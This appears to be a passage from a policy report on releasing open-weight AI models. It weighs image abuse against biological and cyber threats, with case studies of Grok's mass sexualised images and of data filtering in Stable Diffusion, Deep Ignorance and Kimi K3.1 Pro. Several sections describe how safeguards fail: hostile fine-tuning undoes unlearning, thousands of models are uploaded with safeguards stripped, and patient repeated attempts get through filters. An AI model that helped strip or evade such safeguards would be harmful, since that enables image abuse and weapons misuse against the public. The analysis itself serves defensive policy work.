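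Image abuse is thus at best partly reversible for the victim. Death cannot be reversed at all. Other everyday harms are easier to repair, as when a bank refunds a customer who lost money to fraud. For individual victims, then, everyday and catastrophic harms differ in how reversible they are only by degree, and everyday harms vary a good deal among themselves.

### What a society can get back

The contrast is stronger for a society as a whole. People use released models for image abuse against new victims every year, so later measures can still protect many of those who would otherwise be harmed. Suppose a release leads to 500 extra victims a year, or 5,000 over ten years. If better moderation and policing halve the yearly number after two years, the total falls to 3,000. These measures do nothing for the first 1,000 victims, but they spare 2,000 other people even though the weights are still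 public.

An engineered virus that killed 10 million people in a few months would leave far less time for correction. Governments could prepare for the next one, and vaccines might save people late in the outbreak, but most of the harm could come before either helped. Still, only existential catastrophes are irreversible for the society that suffers them. Governments, schools and hospitals carried on through COVID-19, for example.

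Everyday harms could also do lasting social damage, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. But there is little evidence that the damage would be permanent, and people have some experience adjusting to new kinds of forgery.

### The option value of waiting

The ability to correct a mistake matters most when a developer is likely to discover one. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about developing natural land that nobody could later restore, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Someone who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but developing it is permanent. If useful information might arrive in the meantime, keeping both choices open has a value, often called option value. A comparison of the two choices that ignores future learning leaves this value out.

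A release decision has the same structure, because a host can publish the weights later. In an invented example, open weights yield benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and hosted access yields 6 in each. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case weights in circulation cause a loss of 150 in the second period. One period of hosting reveals whether the model is dangerous.

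If the developer releases the weights now, it gets 20 in benefits minus an expected loss of 15. If it hosts the model throughout, it gets 12. If it hosts for one period and then releases only if the model is safe, it gets 6 in the first period, followed by a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 6. The table compares these results with a case in which open weights cause a known loss of 3 in every period, such as from a steady amount of image abuse.

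| Policy | 10% chance of losing 150 | Known cost of 3 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 − 15 = 5 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Host once, then release if safe | 6 + 9 + 0.6 = 15.6 | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Host throughout | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

For the uncertain danger, waiting is best. Without the chance to learn, the developer could get at most 12, so the information is worth 3.6.

Option value can also change a decision that otherwise looks easy. If the chance of danger is 4%, releasing now is worth 14, hosting throughout is worth 12, and waiting is worth 15.84. A developer that compared only the first two would publish the weights, even though waiting is better. If the chance is below about 2.7%, the danger is too unlikely to justify the delay, and immediate release is best.

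When the cost is known, waiting is never the best choice. Its value is always halfway between those of the other two options, because the developer spends one period hosting the model and one with the weights released, and learns nothing that would change its decision. The release still can't be undone, but that matters only if the developer might later want to undo it.

A known harm can still justify restricting a model. If the harm rises from 3 to 5 per period, releasing now is worth 10, waiting 11 and hosting throughout 12, so the developer should never publish the weights. The case for restricting an image generator can therefore be strong without any appeal to option value, if the harm is large enough compared with the benefits of openness.

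Real models don't fit neatly into the two columns. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it was not yet clear how easily people could depict private individuals. DreamBooth appeared the following month, so even a short delay might have been informative. None of the ten open-weight video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined came with any report of a staged release, but by 2025 a delay would have taught their developers less, because they already had three years of experience with images.

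A delay can still help with a known harm if the developer uses the time to change the model. Suppose the developer spends the first period removing sexual content from the training data and retraining, which reduces the harm in the second period from 3 to 1. Waiting is then worth 6 + 9 = 15, compared with 14 for releasing now.

### Objections to waiting

The example assumes that a period of hosting always reveals the danger, but it may not. A host's filters block some of the things people would do with the weights, and a careful attacker has no reason to reveal a plan on someone else's server. Hosting the model first and then releasing it unless a problem appears is better than hosting it throughout only if the hosting period would reveal a real danger at least about 75% of the time. At 50%, that policy is worth only 8.3. Fine-tuning the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, may teach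 a developer more than months of ordinary hosted use. It also takes less time, so it delays the benefits of a release less.

The option to wait is worthless if another company is about to publish an equally dangerous model, because the expected loss is then 15 whatever the first developer does, and waiting only gives up benefits. This is another form of the argument that similar models already exist, and it fails for the same reasons when the second model is easier to use or better known. Competition also means that a group of developers could gain from waiting together even when none of them would gain from waiting alone.

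The most direct objection to delaying a release is the loss of its benefits. In the example these are 4 per period, and the people who lose them may not be the people the delay protects. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models themselves, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. It adds that shutting down American open-weight development would direct users towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. A delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a hospital suffers a cyberattack that one of those tools would have prevented.

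Nobody has a good estimate of what these benefits are worth. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2021 European Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Both figures cover far more than AI models, and neither shows what one more set of weights would add. A developer that calls the risk of its release small because similar models are already available should discount the benefits for the same reason.

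In the example with a 10% danger, immediate release would be the best choice only if open weights yielded nearly 20 per period, more than three times as much as hosting. Many users probably wouldn't gain that much more from open weights than from a hosted model. But hosted access may be worth nothing to a hospital that can't send its records to an outside server.

The objection is much stronger against an indefinite delay, because the lost benefits keep growing while the developer may have nothing left to learn. Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but still supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. A developer can limit the benefits lost to a delay by deciding at the start which test would settle the question and what to do if the result is unclear when the time runs out.

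## How quickly harm is noticed and stopped

Once a model is public, the harm it causes depends partly on how long people take to notice a problem and stop it. The time after release has four parts: from release to the first misuse, from the first misuse until someone who could act notices it, from noticing it to tracing the cause, and from tracing the cause to a response that works. Harm builds up only during the last three, so developers and defenders can use the first to prepare.

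### What a delay costs

If a harm repeats at a steady rate, the total harm is roughly that rate multiplied by the time people take to notice it, trace it and respond. For example, if an image generator adds 1,000 victims of image abuse a month until a response stops the abuse completely, the total number of victims is about 1,000 times the number of months before the abuse stops.

| Case | Months to notice | Months to trace | Months to respond | Victims |
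|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow throughout | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Faster notice | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9,000 |
| Faster response | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7,000 |
| Fast throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

Noticing and stopping the harm quickly rather than slowly reduces the number of victims by three-quarters, even if nobody predicted it. Real responses rarely stop all of the harm, though. If the response in the slow case only halves the monthly rate, another 6,000 people become victims over the following year.

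A single catastrophic event is different because noticing it quickly can't prevent it. A fast response helps with prevention only if a warning sign comes first. Suppose a text model creates a 0.1% chance each month of a biological attack that kills 10 million people. If a warning sign led governments to remove the danger after three months, the chance of an attack that year would be about 0.3%, compared with 1.2% if they did nothing because they had no warning.

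### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users could ask the account to alter someone's photograph, and it would post the result publicly. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that people were using it to undress women in photographs.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, write that interest in the practice surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

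Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images, including those of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented.

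Hourly figures are less useful for judging the total. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported about 6,700 images an hour over one day in early January, and the reported peak was 7,751. The *Times* total averages about 8,300 an hour, which is higher than that peak, so the researchers must have defined or collected the images differently.

Outsiders noticed the surge within days. AI Forensics (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok had generated up to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in minimal attire. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The British media regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews. The cause was clear because Grok's own account had posted the pictures.

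X set its first limit on Grok's image generation between 8 and 9 January. CNN (2026) reported that only paying subscribers could now ask Grok's account for images, but anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X, or Grok's separate website and app, for free. Ding and colleagues use this to illustrate that when a model has several interfaces, limiting one leaves the others open.

On 14 January X said it would stop all users from using the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. The account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. Existing pictures also stayed up. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample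 were still accessible on X on 15 January. In March xAI restricted image generation on the website and app to paying subscribers too. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still sexualised people even when users said those people had not consented.

Some governments acted almost as fast as X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Both restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia after X had added safeguards. Formal investigations have taken far longer. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. Nine months later, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content but had still not issued a provisional finding. The European Commission had also not decided its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break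 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called the case a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

The first limit greatly reduced the number of images, so hosted access gave X a way to correct the problem, and X could have used it a week earlier. If the images had come at an even rate, a limit that stopped them at the end of 2 January would have prevented two-thirds of the nine-day total, or about 1.2 million sexualised images of women. This figure is rough because the daily rate varied and some users would have switched to the button or the app.

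Vergnolle says X responded late because it had never prepared. EU law requires large platforms to assess their own risks each year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. X may also have had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. On 6 January, its head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and his announcement doesn't prove that the traffic delayed the response.

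### Harm from models on private machines

Researchers could measure the Grok surge because the account replied in public, but only xAI could see what users made in private on the app and website. A host's logs therefore help outsiders only if the host shares or acts on them, and hosts may resist scrutiny. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation's research into nonconsensual sexual images on the platform.

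When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has logs to share. Instead, victims, police, journalists or the platforms where generated images end up have to notice the harm. Police can sometimes find a whole group of offenders at once. Kamachee and colleagues report that in early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected with an international online community devoted to AI-generated CSAM.

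Victims have a harder task because they need to know where to look, and few people outside politics will have researchers searching for them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 had pages on these sites with a link to a nudify app beside their biography or portrait, which suggests that a site can invite abuse before it hosts any.

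Shultz and colleagues object that EU rules apply only after the harm has occurred and rely on victims to find and report it. They contrast this with new American and British rules that require removal within 48 hours. The American deadline applies only to images that someone has reported, so it speeds up removal but not discovery. If a victim takes a year to discover an image, it can remain available for that year and for up to two days after it is reported.

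Tracing an image to a model is also harder than it was with Grok. Ding and colleagues observe that nudify apps advertise their use of generative AI but don't name the underlying model. A victim or prosecutor may identify the app and still not know which developer's weights it runs. Police can pursue the app's operator without that information, but a developer can't learn that its safeguards failed unless the model is identified.

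Even after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to a particular file, the response can be slow, as with the deepfake models that stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months. Kamachee and colleagues add that some of the offending models on the site depicted celebrities who were minors when the source pictures were taken. Hugging Face could have stopped new downloads from its own servers at any time. Like X, a distribution platform has the power to act quickly, but that power is useful only if enough people are checking reports and willing to act on them.

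A fast response may also be ineffective. Journalists uncovered Reddit's deepfake forum in December 2017, and Reddit banned it about two months later, in February 2018. The ban removed the forum from Reddit, but many members moved to the site MrDeepFakes, which stayed open for over seven more years. It closed in May 2025, when a company that provided it with an essential service cut it off.

### Warning signs of a catastrophe

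Image abuse comes to light through its victims, but governments and developers need warning signs of a biological attack before anyone is hurt. The available signs differ in how early they appear and how much they reveal.

Capability tests give the earliest warning because a developer can run them before release. A high score on a virology test or a clear result in an uplift study suggests that a model could help an attacker, but neither shows whether anyone intends to attack. The Belfer Center paper on a first AI-enabled terrorist attack notes that developers, in their model reports, and government AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. This is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't indicate when an attack might happen.

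Attempts at misuse are a more specific sign. A company hosting a model may see an account asking how to grow a pathogen and how to avoid the checks on buying one. This is how Anthropic caught the espionage campaign that used Claude. With open weights, this sign disappears, leaving others such as a suspicious order to a DNA synthesis company, a tip to the police or a failed attack. Smaller incidents may also occur before a major one, though that is more likely with cyberattacks than with a contagious virus.

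Rare threats are hard to find even in good logs. Suppose a hosted model has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flagged account in 1,100 would belong to a planner. The host could narrow the list with further checks, but it would need specialist staff, and students and virologists ask many of the same questions as planners. A filter with the same error rates would work much better against image abuse. If 1% of users tried to make nude images of real people, about nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine cases.

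### The adaptation period

When a leading developer's model first shows a dangerous capability, other people have a warning even if nobody has been caught misusing it. They can expect the capability to become widely available later and prepare in the meantime. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that governments should use it to strengthen society's defences, since they are unlikely to be able to hold back a capability indefinitely.

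*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why new capabilities tend to appear first at a few rich developers and reach others later. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper each year to train a model to a given level. More organisations can then afford to reach that level (the "access effect"), while the biggest spenders can train still better models (the "performance effect"). If a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a group with $10 million could match it after a little over four years.

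Open weights can make the wait before other groups get a closed model's abilities much shorter, because a group that downloads a model doesn't have to train one. The length of the wait then depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated this gap at about three months on average. That estimate is over a year old and concerns general ability, so the gap for one dangerous skill today could be shorter or longer.

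Three months is enough time to improve some defences. Software companies can often fix a known flaw within weeks, and trusted defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find thousands of flaws. But getting DNA synthesis companies in many countries to screen their orders, or stockpiling protective equipment, could easily take years. For biological defences, an adaptation period of a few months mainly gives governments time to start, and they would do better to start before any model has the capability.

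A developer's release policy can change how long defenders have before a frontier capability appears in an open-weight model. If open-weight models trail the frontier by three months and the leading open-weight developer waits one more month to release, defenders get a third more time. They get no time if that developer reaches the frontier itself and publishes its weights immediately.

An adaptation period can also help with everyday harms, but only if someone uses it to adapt, and the record here is less encouraging. Developers of video generators had three years of experience with images to learn from. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of ten popular open-weight video models about their precautions against intimate deepfakes, only one replied, with few details.

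### What a staged release can reveal

Developers release models in stages partly to catch warning signs while use is still limited. Kamachee and colleagues recommend beta tests and hosted fine-tuning for this purpose, because a developer that sees users trying to make sexual images could remove that ability from the model before publishing its weights.

A trial release is likely to include common misuse but can easily miss rare misuse. If 1% of users would try to make nude images of real people, a trial with 100,000 users should produce about 1,000 attempts. In the earlier example, where one user in a million was planning an attack, a trial with 100,000 randomly chosen users would have less than a 10% chance of including even one planner. The developer would need about three million users for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the planner.

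An uneventful trial is weak evidence about rare misuse. If none of *n* randomly chosen users misuses a model, the true rate of misuse is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a trial of 100,000 users with no misuse, the rate could still be three in 100,000, or 3,000 people among 100 million users.

Test users are rarely a random sample of eventual users, because a careful attacker can wait until the weights are released. Stability AI ran a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion, but there are no reports that it tested for intimate deepfakes. A developer has to look for misuse actively as well as wait for it to appear.

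The Grok case shows that a trial can also underestimate common misuse. People were already using Grok to undress women in May 2025, but the number of images rose about fourteenfold after Musk's posts at the end of December. A small test earlier that year could have shown that the abuse was possible and that some users wanted it, but it would not have predicted the surge, which depended on a trend spreading through a very large network. A few early cases are therefore a good reason to ask what would happen if thousands of people copied them.

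Tests that use malicious fine-tuning, like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, can examine rare misuse even if no dangerous person turns up during the trial. They can't show how many such people there are, but neither could a staged release of any practical length.

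## Whether the same safeguards work against both

A developer whose tests show that a model is dangerous may still want to release it. The developer then needs safeguards that make misuse harder. Much the same safeguards are available against image abuse, biological attacks and cyberattacks, but how well they work varies a lot from one threat to another.

### Filtering an image model's training data

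An image generator learns to draw what its training pictures show, so before training starts, a developer can use a classifier to score each picture for sexual content and discard those that score above a chosen limit.

The three generations of Stable Diffusion are a rough natural experiment. Stability AI used LAION's classifier to remove adult content from version 2's training data, but apparently did little or no filtering of this kind for version 1 or SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues used three explicit terms to search Civitai for images from each generation, and compared the numbers of explicit and ordinary fine-tuned models.

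| Generation | Training pictures | Explicit search hits | Explicit models | Explicit models per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Largely unfiltered | Over 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Version 2 | Adult content filtered out | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Probably unfiltered | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The two large totals are minimums, because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. One of the version 1 searches exceeded that limit, and the SDXL total suggests that all three of its searches did. A picture can also be counted more than once if it appears under several terms. Neither problem matters much, because the gap between versions 1 and 2 is more than a thousandfold.

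However, the gap doesn't show that filtering made explicit use a thousand times rarer. Kamachee and colleagues describe a strong association, and say that changes to the model's design or the community's preferences may also have contributed. Their ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 ordinary models, compared with about 76,000 for version 1, so people hardly adapted version 2 for anything. At version 1's ratio of explicit to ordinary models, version 2 would have had about 460 explicit models instead of 186. By that estimate, filtering cut that ratio by around 60%, and the rest of the gap comes from version 2's unpopularity.

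Filtering may have caused much of that unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles, so other changes may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a developer that expects users to reject a filtered model has a commercial reason not to filter the next one.

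Alibaba's Wan 2.x is the main counterexample. The developers scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it, according to the one sentence on the subject in their technical report. Yet Wan leads in explicit video on Civitai. Among Reddit search hits for ten video models, Wan accounted for 16% on three general forums and 40% on three explicit ones, where only Stable Video Diffusion had more. Wan's general popularity therefore probably doesn't fully explain its use in explicit video.

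Alibaba gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. The company may have set its limit too high, or users may have fine-tuned the model on the kind of material it hadn't been trained on. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make explicit images. They still think filtering helps, because someone has to do that fine-tuning before the model can make them.

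A filter for sexual content also removes lawful material, such as pictures that adults have chosen to publish. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, point out that developers have a more precise option for CSAM. Sexual images of children are always illegal, so a developer can compare its training data with databases of known abuse images. No such database can cover adults, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

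### Filtering biology and hacking

Researchers can test filtering more cleanly on text models by training the same model with and without it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Its strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents. In a less strict version, a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples restored some harmless documents for the last stage of training.

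When there were no multiple-choice options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about threat-related biology. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then acted as attackers, fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards applied after training can withstand, but the filtered models still showed much less knowledge of this biology than an unfiltered one.

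O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They suspect that finding good material would be harder. The papers they used belong to a research collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Someone who wants an image generator to produce nudity can easily find explicit pictures. A thorough filter is therefore likely to last longer against biological misuse than against image abuse.

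The experiment was limited to small models, and it tested knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with such a tool could read the information without the model's help, though a beginner might not understand it.

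OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. When it trained gpt-oss, it reused an earlier model's filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no substantial effect. This is consistent with the other experiment, because a large model may encounter the same fact in many documents and can still learn it if half of them remain.

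Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried filtering out hacking skills before it released the weights of its text model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had seen these skills grow during training and traced them to security material within broader datasets. Moonshot removed that material and the security tasks the model practised during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but kept general coding tasks.

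Moonshot then tested whether models trained with and without the removal could exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model had three attempts to write a working attack for each flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other open-weight models for comparison.

| Model | Tasks solved |
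|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reversed 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, about a sixth. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only that its weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did keep the model's score below DeepSeek's. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on three new simulated networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model was the first open-weight one to match Anthropic's hosted model from June.

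One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot AI started late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so the removal could not affect what K3 had already learned. Another likely reason is that finding a flaw to attack it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and poorly on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking seems to fall between the two, because it uses some specific facts and a lot of general coding skill. The same may be true of sexual images, since a model that draws people well already has most of the skill it needs.

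### Removing abilities after training

Developers can also change a finished model. The most common method is to train it to refuse certain requests, which doesn't remove its ability to carry them out. Refusals can fail even when no one has tampered with them. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

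"Unlearning" methods try to suppress the ability itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics while leaving its processing of other topics alone. At first it worked about as well as filtering. Unlike filtering, it also made it hard for the model to use dangerous information that someone gave it. But even harmless fine-tuning soon brought the knowledge back, so a company that adapted such a model to its own business could remove the safeguard by accident. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection, although no combination withstood every attack.

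Casper writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best methods of this kind usually resist a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Results for image generators are a little more encouraging. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit content while still letting the model learn from ordinary pictures. However, step counts for such different models aren't directly comparable, and most unlearning methods for image generators are also brittle.

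A couple of hundred steps would deter most casual offenders if each had to do the work, but one person can do it and publish the result. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. How easily an unskilled user can find a copy without a safeguard may matter more than how many steps the safeguard withstands. This applies both to a teenager who wants a fake nude image and to a beginner who wants help with a virus.

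### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, helps prevent misuse only if the developer is willing to change or withhold the model if the results are bad.

OpenAI used its test to estimate how dangerous the model could be made. In biology, the maliciously fine-tuned model did worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests than o3, a hosted model the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. Wallace and colleagues also trained a version on 264 computer security puzzles. Its scores barely improved, and it solved none of the tasks in simulated networks without hints. In biology, most of the gain had come from ending refusals and improving web browsing. Neither helped with hacking, because the model had never refused those tasks and seldom found anything useful online.

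OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss could not reach the High level in cybersecurity either. Wallace and colleagues admit they may have underestimated the model, because they had little training data, used simple tools and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Another team might get further. The result also applied only to gpt-oss. Fourteen months later, Moonshot's open-weight model was producing working attacks on real software.

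Someone will eventually get explicit images out of almost any image generator, so the developer needs to know how little effort that takes. If an unskilled person can make a convincing fake of a classmate in ten minutes, many more people will do it than if it takes a week, even if the images are equally good. So the developer can use the same hostile fine-tuning on both models, but it should measure the greatest ability it can produce in the text model and the least effort needed to misuse the image generator. None of the ten video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported any test of this kind.

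### Checking who the users are

A host can require people to prove who they are before using a model. OpenAI used a weak version of this check for DALL·E 2, requiring users to verify an email address and say what they planned to do. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale, although researchers did get some sexual content past its safeguards. But OpenAI also filtered the training data, the requests and the images, and an email address is easy to get, so registration may have done little to prevent such misuse.

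Stricter checks are more practical for biology because few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could filter this knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users could search. A university or company could vouch for its virologists, and checking 20,000 specialists is manageable. It would be much harder to check 100 million people who want to edit photographs, and neither the checks nor an employer or professional body could show which of them planned to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

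Identity checks could still reduce image abuse by making offenders easier to trace. A student who has given a real name may worry that the school or the police will find out. But a group planning an attack may have false or stolen identities, and a person who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear being traced. The state-backed group that used Claude for espionage was evidently able to get access to it.

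None of these checks can follow a model onto other people's computers.

### Platforms and licences

After an open-weight release, a distribution platform can search for models made for abuse, delete them and ban the people who upload them. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms that often signal such models and found over 29,000 results. The figure is not a count of abusive models, because a suggestive name doesn't prove what a model does, but it shows that platforms could find many candidates for review with a simple search.

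Platforms can also act against tools that other safeguards miss. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 nudify programs, which draw on open-source face-swapping models developed since 2017. The programs' makers designed them for abuse, so they have no reason to filter the training data. Blocking words doesn't help either, because the user uploads a photograph and types nothing. Ding and Suresh call for rules that also cover these tools, and name code-hosting sites, search engines and card companies among the businesses that support the tools.

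Moderation is less effective against catastrophic misuse. A platform can often guess the purpose of an explicit adapter that depicts an actress. It's much harder to tell why somebody uploaded a text model that never refuses, since security researchers use such models too. Deleting the model could still keep it from beginners, but a capable group needs only one copy and can make its own if the platform deletes the public ones.

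A licence is the weakest of these safeguards because it is so hard to enforce. Five of the ten video models have licences that prohibit NCII, but there is little sign that the wording makes a difference. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections about NCII, yet the model's share of Reddit search hits was 24% on general forums and 46% on explicit ones. Wan's licence doesn't mention NCII, and Wan's share was also higher on explicit forums, by a similar margin. This is weak evidence, since much explicit video is lawful and wouldn't break either licence.

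Licence terms may have more influence on companies, which have a reputation and assets to protect. An app store could cite a broken licence when it removes a nudify app. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter somebody planning mass murder.

### Stopping most people or stopping a few

Most of these safeguards make misuse harder without making it impossible. This can prevent a great deal of everyday harm. If 100,000 people a year each tried to make a nude image of somebody they know, a safeguard that stopped 95% of them would prevent 95,000 images, even if the 5,000 most determined offenders carried on.

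Now suppose 20 people try to use a text model to plan a biological attack, and a safeguard again stops 95% of them. One person gets through, probably the most skilled and patient of the 20. If that person posed almost all the danger, the safeguard removed very little of it. This is the main argument for treating the two kinds of harm differently. Friction is enough to prevent most image abuse, but a developer has to stop the few most capable people to prevent a catastrophe.

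The argument depends on how dangerous the other 19 are. In the table, the person who gets through always has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, so the expected number of attacks with the safeguard is 0.05. The chance for each of the others varies.

| Chance for each of the other 19 | Expected attacks without the safeguard | Expected attacks with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0519 | 0.05 | 4% |
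| 0.1% | 0.069 | 0.05 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 79% |

The argument describes the first row well but not the last. Even a 4% reduction can be worth having, because it would prevent 19,000 expected deaths if an attack would kill 10 million people. But a developer couldn't cite that reduction as a reason to think the release was safe, because 96% of the danger would remain.

Patience can matter as much as skill. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding. A host may notice the failed attempts, but not if the model runs on a private machine. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to have a 75% chance of solving a typical professional-level security puzzle. They thought a well-resourced group might make that many attempts in private, for example to search published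 code for flaws, but would hesitate to do so on a live system where defenders could detect them.

A few skilled people can also undo much of the benefit of friction against image abuse. Suppose one of the 5,000 remaining offenders builds an app, and 20,000 people the safeguard had stopped use it. The number of victims then rises to 25,000 a year, and the safeguard's effect falls from 95% to 75%. Offenders who make CSAM can also be organised and persistent, like the online community whose members police arrested in 2025. Safeguards aimed at casual users therefore work much better if platforms and payment companies also stop skilled offenders from serving those users.

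### Whether the most dangerous people are skilled

Whether catastrophic misuse requires skilled people depends partly on the kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced groups that use AI to do more of what they already do, which is close to the first row of the table. Moonshot's removal of hacking material would probably not stop such a group, though it might slow it down or lead it to choose another model.

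In biology, AI companies worry a great deal about people with little skill. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, covers help to beginners. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with only a basic scientific education obtain or make biological weapons. If beginners are the main new danger, the last row is a better guide, and friction could remove much of the added risk.

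Nobody knows which row fits today's models. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners, which favours the upper rows, but the models it tested are now more than a year old. As models get better at guiding people through practical work, beginners may account for more of the danger. Safeguards that stop only beginners would then prevent more attacks, though experts would probably become more dangerous too.

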